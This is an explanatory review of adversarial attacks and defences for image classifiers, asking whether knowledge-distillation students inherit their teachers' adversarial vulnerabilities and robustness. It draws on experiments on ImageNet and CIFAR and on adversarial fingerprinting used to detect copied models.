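# Do students inherit their teachers' adversarial vulnerability and robustness in knowledge distillation?

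## Adversarial examples, distillation and how inheritance is measured

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, because a large network may be accurate but take too much time or computing power to run on a phone. A small network trained this way often does better than the same network trained on the data alone.

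A very small, carefully chosen change to an image can make a neural network classifier give a wrong label with high confidence. Some networks resist such attacks much better than others, usually because their developers trained them to. Besides accuracy, a student might therefore inherit the particular ways its teacher goes wrong under attack and any resistance the teacher has. Most of the evidence on both comes from image classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

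### Attacks and how to score them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines x′ as an adversarial example for a correctly classified input x if x′ lies within distance ε of x and the model assigns it to a different class. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget, and distance usually means the largest change to any single colour value in the image. A common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which allows each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to change by at most 8.

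*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. The model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, moving every input value by ε in whichever direction raises the total increases the output by εmn. For a fixed ε, this effect grows with n. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions to the total mostly cancel.

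Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), treats a deep network as if it were linear near x. It computes the input gradient, meaning the direction and rate at which the model's loss changes as the input changes, and takes one full-sized step along its signs:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

L is the loss, which is high when the model's answer is far from the true label y. On MNIST with ε = 0.25 (pixel values between 0 and 1), one ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of the images that FGSM produced.

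Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same idea with many small steps. After each step of size η, the attack clips the result back into the allowed region around x, which the symbol Π stands for:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \eta \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

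PGD as people actually run it can overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein traced many of its failures to the fixed step size and to the standard loss, whose gradient can round to zero when a network is very confident (a form of gradient masking). They built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that shrink their step size when progress stalls. The third, FAB, is an existing gradient-based attack of a different design, and the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model and uses no gradients. When they ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models, robustness was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models.

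Distillation studies usually measure robustness by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. This is an upper estimate of the model's true robustness, because a stronger attack can only lower it. Robust accuracies measured with 20-step PGD and with AutoAttack are therefore not directly comparable, and the literature includes many of both.

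### Training against attacks

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout its training and train it on the results. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner part finds the worst change δ within the budget, in practice by running PGD. The outer part adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss under that change. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. This training takes more computation because every step includes a whole attack.

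There is often a price in ordinary accuracy too. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts: inputs that the model gets wrong anyway, and inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. They give a toy problem in which the true label alternates along a line in stretches of length ε. A classifier with no ordinary errors is then wrong on every input under attack, whereas one that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time either way. Their method, TRADES, makes the trade explicit. It adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for any difference between the network's output on x and its output on an attacked copy of x, in the form

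$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y, f(x)\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they match. A larger λ increases robustness but lowers accuracy. Many of the robust teachers in distillation experiments were trained with TRADES.

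### The distillation loss

A classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained students to match the teacher's probabilities, reasoning that the small ones carry information. For example, a teacher may give one handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. The student can learn from this which 2s look like 3s, but probabilities so close to zero barely affect the loss.

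Their remedy was to divide all the logits by a temperature τ before the softmax. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 20, the 3 in the first example rises to about half the probability of the 2, and the 7 to about a third. The loss on one labelled example is then

$$\alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(T(x)/\tau\big)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(S(x)/\tau\big)\Big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, \mathrm{softmax}(S(x))\big)$$

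where T(x) and S(x) are the logits of teacher and student. The weight α sets how much the student copies the teacher and how much it fits the true labels. At α = 1 it never uses the labels, and at α = 0 the teacher drops out and this is ordinary training. The factor τ² is bookkeeping: raising the temperature shrinks the gradients from the teacher's part by about 1/τ², and multiplying by τ² keeps the balance where α put it. After training, the student runs at temperature 1. Hinton and colleagues also showed that at high temperatures the first term amounts to making the student's logits equal to the teacher's, up to a constant shift. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still gives the loss in essentially this form, though researchers also distil by matching a network's internal features instead of its outputs.

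Settings vary a good deal between experiments. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) mostly used α = 1. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (Shao, Yi and colleagues, 2021) gave the teacher and the labels equal weight and set the temperature to 1. Any comparison of their results has to account for these differences.

An early result from Hinton and colleagues gives some reason to hope that robustness might pass to a student. Their large MNIST network, trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, made 67 test errors, while a smaller network trained normally made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs at temperature 20, although none of its training images were shifted. Some of what the teacher had learned from shifted images evidently passed to the student through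 the teacher's outputs on unshifted ones.

### Two questions and their controls

Testing whether a student inherits its teacher's adversarial vulnerability requires comparing it with an independent student, a network with the same architecture trained on the true labels without a teacher. The success rate of attacks transferred from the teacher to the student is not enough, because adversarial examples made for one model often fool others too. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, images built to fool an adversarially trained MNIST network caused 40.9% errors on an ordinary one. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) attacked the teacher, kept only the images that fooled it, and showed those to a distilled student and an independent one. They then compared the two students' fooling rates, the share of adversarial images that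 change a model's prediction. The difference between the rates measures the effect of inheritance.

That gap could also arise if distillation made the student easier to fool with any attack. Ojha and colleagues therefore also tested images built against an unrelated network. If distillation makes the student easier to fool with attacks built against its teacher, but not with those built against the unrelated network, the student has inherited something specific to its teacher.

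Measuring whether a robust teacher produces a robust student requires a different test. The attacker has full access to each network's gradients, and robust accuracy is compared at the same perturbation budget. The teacher's robust accuracy shows how much robustness there was to inherit. An ordinarily trained network of the student's size provides a baseline, which is close to zero on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An adversarially trained network of the same size shows whether distillation improves on adversarially training a small network directly. Clean accuracy should be reported with all of these results, because a network can gain robustness by losing accuracy on clean inputs.

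In clean-input distillation, the student never sees attacked images, so any robustness it shows must have come through the teacher's outputs. In adversarial distillation, the student trains on attacked images to match a robust teacher, which makes the method a form of adversarial training with better labels.

### Why copying on clean inputs may not be enough

Let h(x) = S(x) − T(x) be the gap between the student's score and the teacher's at input x. Distillation on clean inputs makes h small at the training inputs. An attacker, however, works at x + δ, somewhere else inside the budget, and there the most one can guarantee is

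$$|h(x+\delta)| \le |h(x)| + \varepsilon K$$

where K is the steepest slope of h within the budget around x. The argument is short. Start at h(x) and move a distance of at most ε. The value cannot change by more than K for each unit of distance, so it cannot change by more than εK in all. (K is a Lipschitz constant, and *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) states the general rule in the same terms.) Training pushes the first term on the right towards zero. The loss contains nothing that controls the second.

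The other training images don't help much either, since two different photographs nearly always differ by far more than 8/255 at some pixel. Shao and colleagues illustrate this with a "perfect student", whose distillation loss is exactly zero on every training input. This student can still disagree with its teacher right beside any of those inputs, because the loss doesn't constrain the derivative of h there.

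The second term can be large even when every slope is small. For a budget on each pixel, K is the sum of the slopes over all input values, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. If S and T are class probabilities whose slopes differ by 0.01 per input value, K is about 31. At a budget of 8/255, the guarantee then allows a gap of 0.96, almost the full range of a probability.

A one-dimensional example shows the consequence. Let the teacher be T(x) = x and the student S(x) = 10x − 9, with a positive score meaning class A and a negative score class B. The student imitates the teacher perfectly on the only training input, x = 1, where both output 1. The teacher's answer flips once x falls below 0, a change of 1, while the student's flips once x falls below 0.9, a change of 0.1. A perturbation budget of 0.5 is therefore enough to change the student's answer at this input but not the teacher's.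 The gap h(x) = 9x − 9 has slope 9, and at x = 0.9 it has grown to 0.9 in magnitude, exactly what the bound allows.

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) shows that the change needed to flip a decision is at least the margin (the lead of the winning class over its rival) divided by the steepest slope of that lead nearby. In the example, this lower bound is 1/1 for the teacher and 1/10 for the student, because distillation copied the teacher's margin but did not match its slope.

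This shows only that a student can fail to inherit its teacher's robustness, not that it always does. The bound is an upper limit, and a real student may well stay far below it, since its slopes depend on its architecture and on how training fills in the space between examples. In experiments on CIFAR-10, some students have inherited robustness and others have not.

Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, measured the gap directly. They trained robust teachers, distilled smaller students from them in the ordinary way, and then used PGD to search around each test image for the point where the two networks' probabilities differed most. On CIFAR-10 the average of the largest gaps found was 0.28 at a budget of 4/255 and 0.67 at 20/255. They also counted how often teacher and student gave the same class on the clean image and PGD could not pull them apart:

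| Dataset | Budget | Ordinary distillation | Three adversarial distillation methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.025 | 96.3% | 96.7–97.7% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 68.7% | 90.0–91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 60% | 67–80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 13% | 31–43% |

Teacher and student agree well close to the image and less and less further out, as one would expect if their slopes differ. The CIFAR-10 figures need some caution because the networks were small, the count includes images on which the pair disagreed before any attack, and every figure is a whole percentage, which suggests a test sample of around a hundred images.

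In the one-dimensional pair, every successful attack on the teacher also fools the student, because any change that flips the teacher takes x below 0, where the student's score is below −9. The student therefore inherited all of its teacher's vulnerability, even though it inherited little of its robustness.

With more dimensions, an attack on the teacher may not transfer to the student. Suppose inputs have two coordinates and every training input lies on the line where they are equal. A teacher that reads only the first coordinate and a student that reads only the second can agree on all the training data. An attacker following the teacher's gradient changes only the first coordinate, so the student's output does not change. Photographs also occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel settings, so a distillation loss on photographs leaves the student's behavior unconstrained in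 many directions.

Whether an attack transfers between two models depends on whether their input gradients point the same way. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) tested this on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The more closely two models' gradients aligned, the more similar the attacks built on them were. Transfer also depended on the size of the target's gradients, and steeper models were easier to fool. In the one-dimensional example above, the teacher and student both rise with x, so their gradients align perfectly, but the student is ten times as steep. In the two-coordinate example, the gradients are at right angles.

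## Attacks on ImageNet teachers tried on their students

Whether distillation tends to align the input gradients of real networks is an empirical question. Ojha and colleagues (NeurIPS 2023) measured the consequence of such alignment on ImageNet by comparing the fooling rates of distilled and independent students.

### Three ways to copy a teacher

Every student trained on the true labels plus one of three imitation losses.

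Output matching is the distillation loss given earlier, here at a temperature of 4. Feature matching (often called Hint) uses a layer near the middle of the network instead of the outputs. A small extra set of weights converts the student's activations (the numbers the layer passes on) to the same dimensions as the teacher's, and the loss is the squared difference between the two. Contrastive distillation uses the activations just before the final layer. It pulls the student's activations for an image towards the teacher's for the same image and pushes them away from the teacher's for 16,384 others. A student can do well on this loss without reproducing the teacher's activations, as long as its activations for each image resemble the teacher's for that image more than the teacher's for any other.

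None of the losses uses the teacher's gradients, and no student saw an attacked image during training.

The four teacher-student pairs were ResNet50 to ResNet18, VGG19 to VGG11, VGG19 to ResNet18, and a vision transformer (ViT) to ResNet18. The ResNets and VGGs are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch influence every other.

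Ojha and colleagues attacked each teacher on 5,000 random test images with five steps of iterative FGSM, which is PGD started from the unaltered image. The attack changed the teacher's prediction on 85% to 87% of the images. They tested the students only on these successful attacks, so a student identical to its teacher would change its prediction on all of them.

### How many images fooled the students

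| Teacher and student | Independent student | Output matching | Feature matching | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 to ResNet18 | 44.2% | 52.0% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| VGG19 to VGG11 | 62.3% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| VGG19 to ResNet18 | 36.2% | 43.0% | 47.7% | 49.0% |
| ViT to ResNet18 | 21.9% | 21.6% | 23.3% | 23.5% |
| VGG19 to VGG11, images made against an unrelated ResNet18 | 69.0% | 70.5% | 70.7% | 70.6% |

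About 4,240 images fooled the ResNet50 teacher. Roughly 1,870 of them also fooled the independent ResNet18, and between 2,050 and 2,200 fooled the distilled students. Most of the overlap therefore occurs without distillation, which adds roughly 180 to 330 images. Every distilled student still resisted about 2,000 of the images that fooled its teacher.

The effect was larger in other comparisons, such as feature matching from VGG19 to VGG11, which added 17.5 points, or about 760 images. Ojha and colleagues repeated the test with three more convolutional pairs on CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset related to CIFAR-10, and found increases of 6.8 to 31.4 points. In all 18 comparisons between convolutional networks across the two datasets, the distilled student was easier to fool than the independent one. The size of the gap was much less consistent. On ImageNet, each of the three methods produced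 the largest gap for one of the three convolutional pairs.

The small number of networks is a bigger concern than chance in the choice of images. With 4,240 images, a rate near 45% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the smallest convolutional gap is 4.2 points. But there was only one teacher of each kind, and each method produced only two students per pair, from different random seeds. The two output-matching students of ResNet50 differed by roughly 3 to 5 points, about as much as the whole effect of feature matching in that pair.

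Distilled students were also slightly more accurate on clean images, at 70.6% to 71.0% against 70.0% for the independent ResNet18 in the ResNet50 pair. Ojha and colleagues checked whether this gain explained the higher fooling rate by picking loss weights that gave no gain in accuracy. These students scored 69.2% to 70.1%, and the teacher's adversarial images still fooled them more often than the independent student. In the main results, feature matching from VGG19 to ResNet18 also raised accuracy by less than 0.2 points while raising the fooling rate by 11.5 points. The training lengths differed slightly, with 90 passes through the data for independent students and 100 for distilled ones.

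The attack itself is harder to assess, because Ojha and colleagues give the number of steps but not the perturbation budget. It was probably mild, since a fooling rate of 85% is low for an undefended network. Strong attacks usually bring such networks close to zero accuracy. A mild attack leaves many images only just over the teacher's decision boundary, where a student with a slightly different boundary can still classify them correctly. A stronger attack would presumably raise the rates for all the students and might widen the gap at first, but it would eventually have to close, because no rate can exceed 100%.

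### Whose vulnerability is it?

The last row of the table is the control. Images built against an unrelated ResNet18 fooled the independent VGG11 69.0% of the time and the distilled ones 70.5% to 70.7%, a gap of about 1.5 points. Images built against the teacher produced gaps of 7.4 to 17.5 points, so distillation did not simply make VGG11 easier to fool in general. Perhaps 1.5 points of the effect come from general fragility, which would leave 6 to 16 points that depend on the teacher.

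Ojha and colleagues ran this control on only one pair. They did not run it on ResNet50 to ResNet18, which has the smallest gaps of the convolutional pairs. The control also doesn't show whether the student picked up weaknesses specific to this VGG19 or those of VGG19s in general.

That distinction matters because attack transfer depends heavily on architecture. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, built attacks on 69 ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy, using 50-step PGD at 8/255, and tested them on one another. When their logarithmic scores are converted to percentages, an attack on one ResNet-50 fooled another that differed only in its random starting weights about 69% of the time, compared with about 15% for a typical pair of different architectures. So an attack on one VGG19 should often work on other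 VGG19s. Ojha and colleagues did not test their student on images made against a second VGG19 trained from a different seed, which would show whether the student had inherited anything specific to its teacher. Other researchers have instead searched for images that fool a network's copies but not independently trained networks.

Hwang and colleagues also found that the training recipe matters a good deal. When two ResNet-50s were trained under different regimes, such as different data augmentation or a different kind of supervision, attacks made on one fooled the other only about 26% of the time. The students' consistent movement towards the teacher is more convincing because distillation also changes the recipe, which might have been expected to move a student away from other networks in general.

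### Outputs as distances

Ojha and colleagues explain the inheritance geometrically. A classifier's probability for an image reflects how far the image lies from the decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes. An image that gets 99% for "cat" is far from the boundary, and one that gets 55% is close to it. An independent student learns from the labels only which side of the boundary each training image belongs on, and many boundaries satisfy that. A distilled student also learns from the teacher's probabilities how far each image should be from the boundary, so its boundary has to touch a circle of that radius around every training point.

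The argument is exact for linear classifiers. A score w·x + b on m input values has m + 1 unknowns. Each training image gives the distilled student one equation, because its score must equal the teacher's. If m + 1 images do not all lie on one hyperplane, the only solution is the teacher itself. An independent student only has to satisfy inequalities, so it can differ from the teacher.

A linear teacher with score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 gives the training points (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) scores of 1, 3 and −2. A linear student distilled from these scores recovers the teacher's function exactly. An independent student trained only on the signs of the scores can fit them perfectly with 1 − 2x₂. An FGSM attack on the teacher at (0,0), with a budget of 0.3 per coordinate, moves the point to (−0.3, 0.3). The teacher and the distilled student both score the new point −0.5, which is wrong, while the independent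 student scores it 0.4, which is still right.

The equations require the student to match the teacher, but in deep networks the student's output probabilities often still differ greatly from the teacher's, even when the student has the capacity to match them perfectly, as Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* Ojha and colleagues' students were also trained to fit the labels, and in some pairs the teacher's outputs had a weight of only 0.1 or 0.2.

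Ojha and colleagues' evidence that the same holds in deep networks comes from MNIST. They trained a teacher on plain digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto photographs, and trained the students on plain digits only. They then measured how much the decision regions of teacher and student overlapped. On coloured digits the overlap was 0.42 for the independent student, 0.47 with contrastive distillation, 0.67 with output matching and 0.80 with feature matching. On plain digits all four students scored between 0.91 and 0.93, with the contrastive student slightly below the independent one.

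The measure comes from Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*. They lay a plane through three images, have both networks classify a grid of points on it, and compare the answers. On CIFAR-10, they found that distillation brought the student's decision regions closer to the teacher's for almost every pair of architectures. But they chose these planes to see how networks behave on and between real images, and deliberately avoided the narrow margins in adversarial directions that earlier plots had shown. An attack makes a tiny move in a direction that will almost never lie in such a plane, so two networks could agree on nearly all of the grid and still have quite different adversarial examples.

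Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary*, had already compared the adversarial directions of teachers and students. They attacked the two networks separately, moving each CIFAR-10 test image until it just crossed each network's boundary, and compared the two moves by length and angle. Output matching made the lengths more alike but hardly changed the angles. This supports half of the geometric explanation, that distances to the boundary pass to the student. The other half, direction, matters more for transferred attacks because they depend on aligned gradients. To pass on the direction as well, Heo and colleagues had to train the student on images they had pushed to the teacher's boundary.

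Both results could be right. Output matching raised the fooling rate by 7 or 8 points in Ojha and colleagues' convolutional pairs on ImageNet. Turning the student's gradients slightly towards the teacher's might be enough to cause that increase. This is a guess, because nobody has measured the angles between the gradients and the fooling rates on the same networks.

### The transformer teacher

The geometric argument should also apply to the fourth pair, because it doesn't depend on architecture. A vision transformer's probabilities reflect distances from its boundary just as well as a VGG19's do, so a ResNet18 trained to match them should have ended up with a boundary closer to the transformer's and with more of its weaknesses.

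Distillation from the transformer didn't make the ResNet18 students noticeably more vulnerable to its adversarial images. Those images fooled the independent ResNet18 about 940 times out of 4,290 and the distilled ResNet18s between 925 and 1,010 times. The largest gap is 1.5 points, the same as in the unrelated-network control. Distillation still raised the students' accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points, about as much as it did for the ResNet18s that learned from VGG19.

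Weak distillation is one possible reason. The contrastive loss had a weight of 0.2 in this pair, against 0.8 to 1.2 in the convolutional pairs, so the contrastive result is not a fair test. Weak distillation is less likely to explain the output matching result, because output matching had the same weights as in VGG19 to VGG11, where it added 7.4 points.

Ojha and colleagues attribute this to the difference in architecture, and they have some direct evidence. They measured how similar the teacher's and student's internal activations were at seven depths. Distilling ResNet50 into ResNet18 made the activations more alike at corresponding depths. Distilling Swin-Tiny, another transformer, into ResNet18 left them about as dissimilar as before, except at the layer that the loss targeted. The student had learned to produce similar outputs in its own way, so its own architecture determines how it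 responds to small pixel changes in the training images.

Convolutional students also fail to inherit other properties of transformers. On images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, the ViT teacher relied on shape far more than a ResNet18 does, with a shape score of 0.615 against 0.21. After distillation, the students scored 0.20 to 0.22. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), a ResNet-50 distilled from the transformer DeiT-S roughly matched its teacher's accuracy on clean images but did 7.0 points worse on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs.

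The transformer also shared less vulnerability with ResNet18 to begin with. The independent ResNet18 was 70.0% accurate in all three pairs that used it, but its fooling rate was 44% on images from ResNet50, 36% on those from VGG19 and 22% on those from the transformer. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) also reports unexpectedly low transfer between transformers and other networks, on both CIFAR and ImageNet.

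So the geometric explanation also requires the student's architecture to fill the space between training images in roughly the way the teacher's does. Otherwise, matched distances can't pick out something close to the teacher's boundary. In the linear case this requirement is met automatically, because teacher and student are the same kind of function. It seems to be met well enough between VGG19 and ResNet18, but not when a transformer teaches ResNet18. Whether it is met when a convolutional network teaches a transformer is an open question. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) found that a transformer distilled from a convolutional network agreed with that network's decisions more than a transformer trained on labels did, but those decisions were on ordinary images, and Ojha and colleagues attacked no pair of this kind.

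### Later work on image classifiers

There does not seem to be a direct replication that makes attacks on the teacher and tries them on both a distilled student and an independent one. The closest later studies use a different comparison or a different attack direction.

*Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) compares ways of shrinking ResNets and finds that distilled networks beat their own teachers' accuracy by 20% to 60% under heavy attacks. This need not conflict with inheritance, because the study compares students with their teachers and not with independent students. Every student in Ojha and colleagues' experiment also resisted many images that fooled its teacher. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) does include independent controls, but it tests errors planted in a language-model teacher.

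Other researchers attack the student and try the resulting images on the teacher or on other networks. The purpose is practical, since an attacker who cannot see inside a model can distil a copy and look for adversarial examples there. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) distils one student from several teachers with different architectures, attacks the student, and tests the images on networks that took no part in the distillation. These images fool the outside networks about as often as images built on the whole group of teachers, or more often, and take much less compute to make. This is good evidence that a student's weaknesses are widely shared, but weaker evidence that they came from the teachers, since common weaknesses would transfer anyway.

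*Model Mimic Attack* (2024) uses a student to attack its teacher. The attacker queries the teacher on a set of images, trains the student on the answers, and attacks the student. The paper proves that, under several assumptions, this method finds in a finite number of rounds an adversarial example that also fools the teacher. One assumption is that the student predicts the teacher's class on every queried image and matches the teacher's output probabilities within a small tolerance. Stanton and colleagues often found a looser match in practice, although an attacker who queries only a few thousand images has far less data to fit.

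## Attacks that fool copies of a model but not independent models

Images that fool a teacher and its students, but not networks trained without that teacher, would show that students inherit weaknesses specific to their teacher. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) built such images and called them conferrable in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*.

These attacks were developed to help companies detect copies of their classifiers. A company that sells access to a classifier cannot stop a customer from labelling images with it and training a student on the labels. If the company has a secret set of images on which its classifier and any student make the same mistakes, but independent models do not, it can send them to a suspect model and count how many of the same mistakes it makes. Researchers call such a set a fingerprint.

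### Building the images

A model's owner doesn't know what someone else's copy of it will look like, so the owner trains copies to use as stand-ins. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues trained 18 students on images labelled by the teacher and 18 independent models on the true labels, all ResNet20s like the teacher. If an image fools the students but not the independent models, their shared architecture and training data can't explain the difference.

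Let Transfer(M, x, t) be the share of the models in a group M that assign image x to the wrong class t. With S for the students and R for the independent models, the conferrability score is

$$\mathrm{Confer}(x,t) = \mathrm{Transfer}(S,x,t)\,\big(1-\mathrm{Transfer}(R,x,t)\big)$$

The score is 1 only when every student outputs t and no independent model does. It is 0 when the image fools none of the models or all of them.

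A count of models has no useful gradient, so the search uses a smooth substitute. It averages the students' outputs into Surr(x) and the independent models' outputs into Ref(x), and combines them class by class:

$$M_E(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Surr}(x)\,(1-\mathrm{Ref}(x))\big)$$

The search then changes the image to reduce a loss with three equally weighted parts. The first raises the largest entry of M_E, the second moves the teacher's answer away from its answer on the original image, and the third moves the students' average answer towards the teacher's new one. As in PGD, the search clips the perturbation to the budget.

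Finally, the owner discards every image that scores below 0.95. With 18 students and 18 independent models, a single miss lowers the score to 17/18, or 0.944, so an image passes only if it works on every student and fails on every independent model.

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the fingerprint images and counts how often it gives the teacher's wrong answer. At a budget of 0.025 (about 6/255), Lukas and colleagues classified a model as a copy if it matched the teacher on at least 75% of the images. They set the threshold experimentally, and it rose from 63% at a budget of 0.01 to 87% at the largest budgets.

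### How far students and independent models differed

The images separated students from independent models less cleanly when tested on models that had not been used to build them. At a perturbation budget of 0.025, new independent models gave the intended wrong answer more than half the time, although the images had fooled none of the 18 used in the search. Well-trained students gave that answer about 30 percentage points more often. Lukas and colleagues attribute the independent models' errors partly to the targets, which were often look-alike classes such as cat and dog, and partly to weaknesses shared by networks trained on the same data.

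That gap was large enough to detect copies. Detection is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen copy matches the fingerprint more often than a randomly chosen independent model, which is 0.5 by chance. On a small set of unseen CIFAR-10 models, conferrable examples scored 1.0, meaning that every copy matched more often than every independent model. IPGuard, an earlier fingerprint that uses images near the teacher's decision boundary without considering other models, scored 0.63. Students gave the intended answer on 17.6% of its images, and independent models did so on 16.3%.

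Lukas and colleagues also ran tests on 100 ImageNet classes, with the images shrunk to 32 pixels a side. They used a ResNet20 teacher and trained students and independent models of five architectures. The table shows the share of fingerprint images on which each network gave the same wrong answer as the teacher.

| Architecture | Student | Independent model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 97% | 47% | 50 |
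| ResNet56 | 99% | 50% | 49 |
| DenseNet | 90% | 47% | 43 |
| VGG19 | 76% | 34% | 42 |
| MobileNetV2 | 97% | 61% | 36 |

On full-size ImageNet, Ojha and colleagues found gaps of about 4 to 17.5 points between convolutional students and independent models, using images that only had to fool the teacher. The gaps here are much larger because the images were selected to fool copies but not independent models. The perturbation budget was also large, at 0.15 (about 38/255), and the owner's local set of models could include the same architectures as the test set.

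So some of a student's errors under attack come from its particular teacher. We can't tell how many from Lukas and colleagues' work, because they searched for such errors, discarded the candidate images that failed, and did not report how many they discarded. IPGuard's gap of 1.3 points suggests that an attack built without regard to other models seldom finds such an error.

### What removed the fingerprint

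The fingerprint survived most kinds of copying. It survived fine-tuning, which trains the stolen network a little further, and pruning, which deletes small weights, up to the point where accuracy collapsed. It also survived distillation into DenseNet and VGG students, and distillation from the teacher's top answer alone. The match weakened when the copier replaced some of the teacher's labels with true ones, but the owner could still recognise the copy when half the labels were true.

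Students trained on CINIC, which mixes CIFAR-10 with downsized ImageNet images, matched the fingerprint more often than students trained on CIFAR-10, even though they were about two points less accurate. Independent models trained on CINIC matched it less often than independent models trained on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that the students got the weaknesses from the teacher's answers, because if the weaknesses had come from sharing the teacher's training images, the students trained on CIFAR-10 would have matched more often.

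Two methods removed the fingerprint. The first started from a network already trained on ImageNet and adapted it to CIFAR-10 with the teacher's labels. That network passed 80% accuracy after one pass through the data, and Lukas and colleagues suggest that this left too few updates for the weaknesses to transfer. The fingerprint survived when the copier had only CINIC images to adapt the network with.

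The second was adversarial training on the teacher's labels. These students gave the intended wrong answer on only 15% of the images at a budget of 0.025, and their accuracy was 89.75%, compared with 89.30% for the teacher. Students can learn their teacher's task without its weaknesses, but these students had to train on attacked images to do so.

### Recent tests on distilled copies

Distilled students are among the hardest copies to recognise with adversarial fingerprints. In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) explain this in terms of how far each image lies beyond the teacher's decision boundary.

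Suppose the teacher scores the wrong class higher than the right class by g at the fingerprint image, and each of the copy's scores there is within e of the teacher's. The copy then scores the wrong class higher by at least g − 2e, so it makes the same mistake whenever g is greater than 2e. Pushing the image further past the teacher's decision boundary raises g. But if an independent model scores the right class higher by m on the original image, and each of its scores changes at a rate of at most L, it is guaranteed to keep the right answer only while the perturbation is shorter than m/(2L). A good fingerprint must therefore use a perturbation long enough to make g greater than 2e but shorter than m/(2L).

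For a pruned copy, e is usually small. For a distilled student, e is the gap between student and teacher at an attacked image. Training on clean images does not control this gap, so fewer images can meet both conditions. Yang and colleagues estimated m and L from six local independent models. No image qualified with cautious estimates, 56 qualified with median values, and 1,158 qualified with the loosest setting, though overall detection then fell from an AUC of 0.957 to 0.896. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so other images may also work, but the counts fit the idea that teacher-specific images are scarce.

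They tested the method on a ResNet-18, with 20 distilled students and 120 independent models of ten architectures. One of the rival fingerprints, from Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, uses no attack. It checks whether a suspect model makes the same mistakes as the teacher on ordinary images that the teacher misclassifies, and it performed as well as much more complex methods on two existing benchmarks. The table shows AUCs.

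| Fingerprint | Pruned copies, CIFAR-10 | Distilled students, CIFAR-10 | Distilled students, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.756 | 0.596 |
| One perturbation that fools the teacher on many images | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary mistakes (Godinot and colleagues) | 0.999 | 0.616 | 0.592 |
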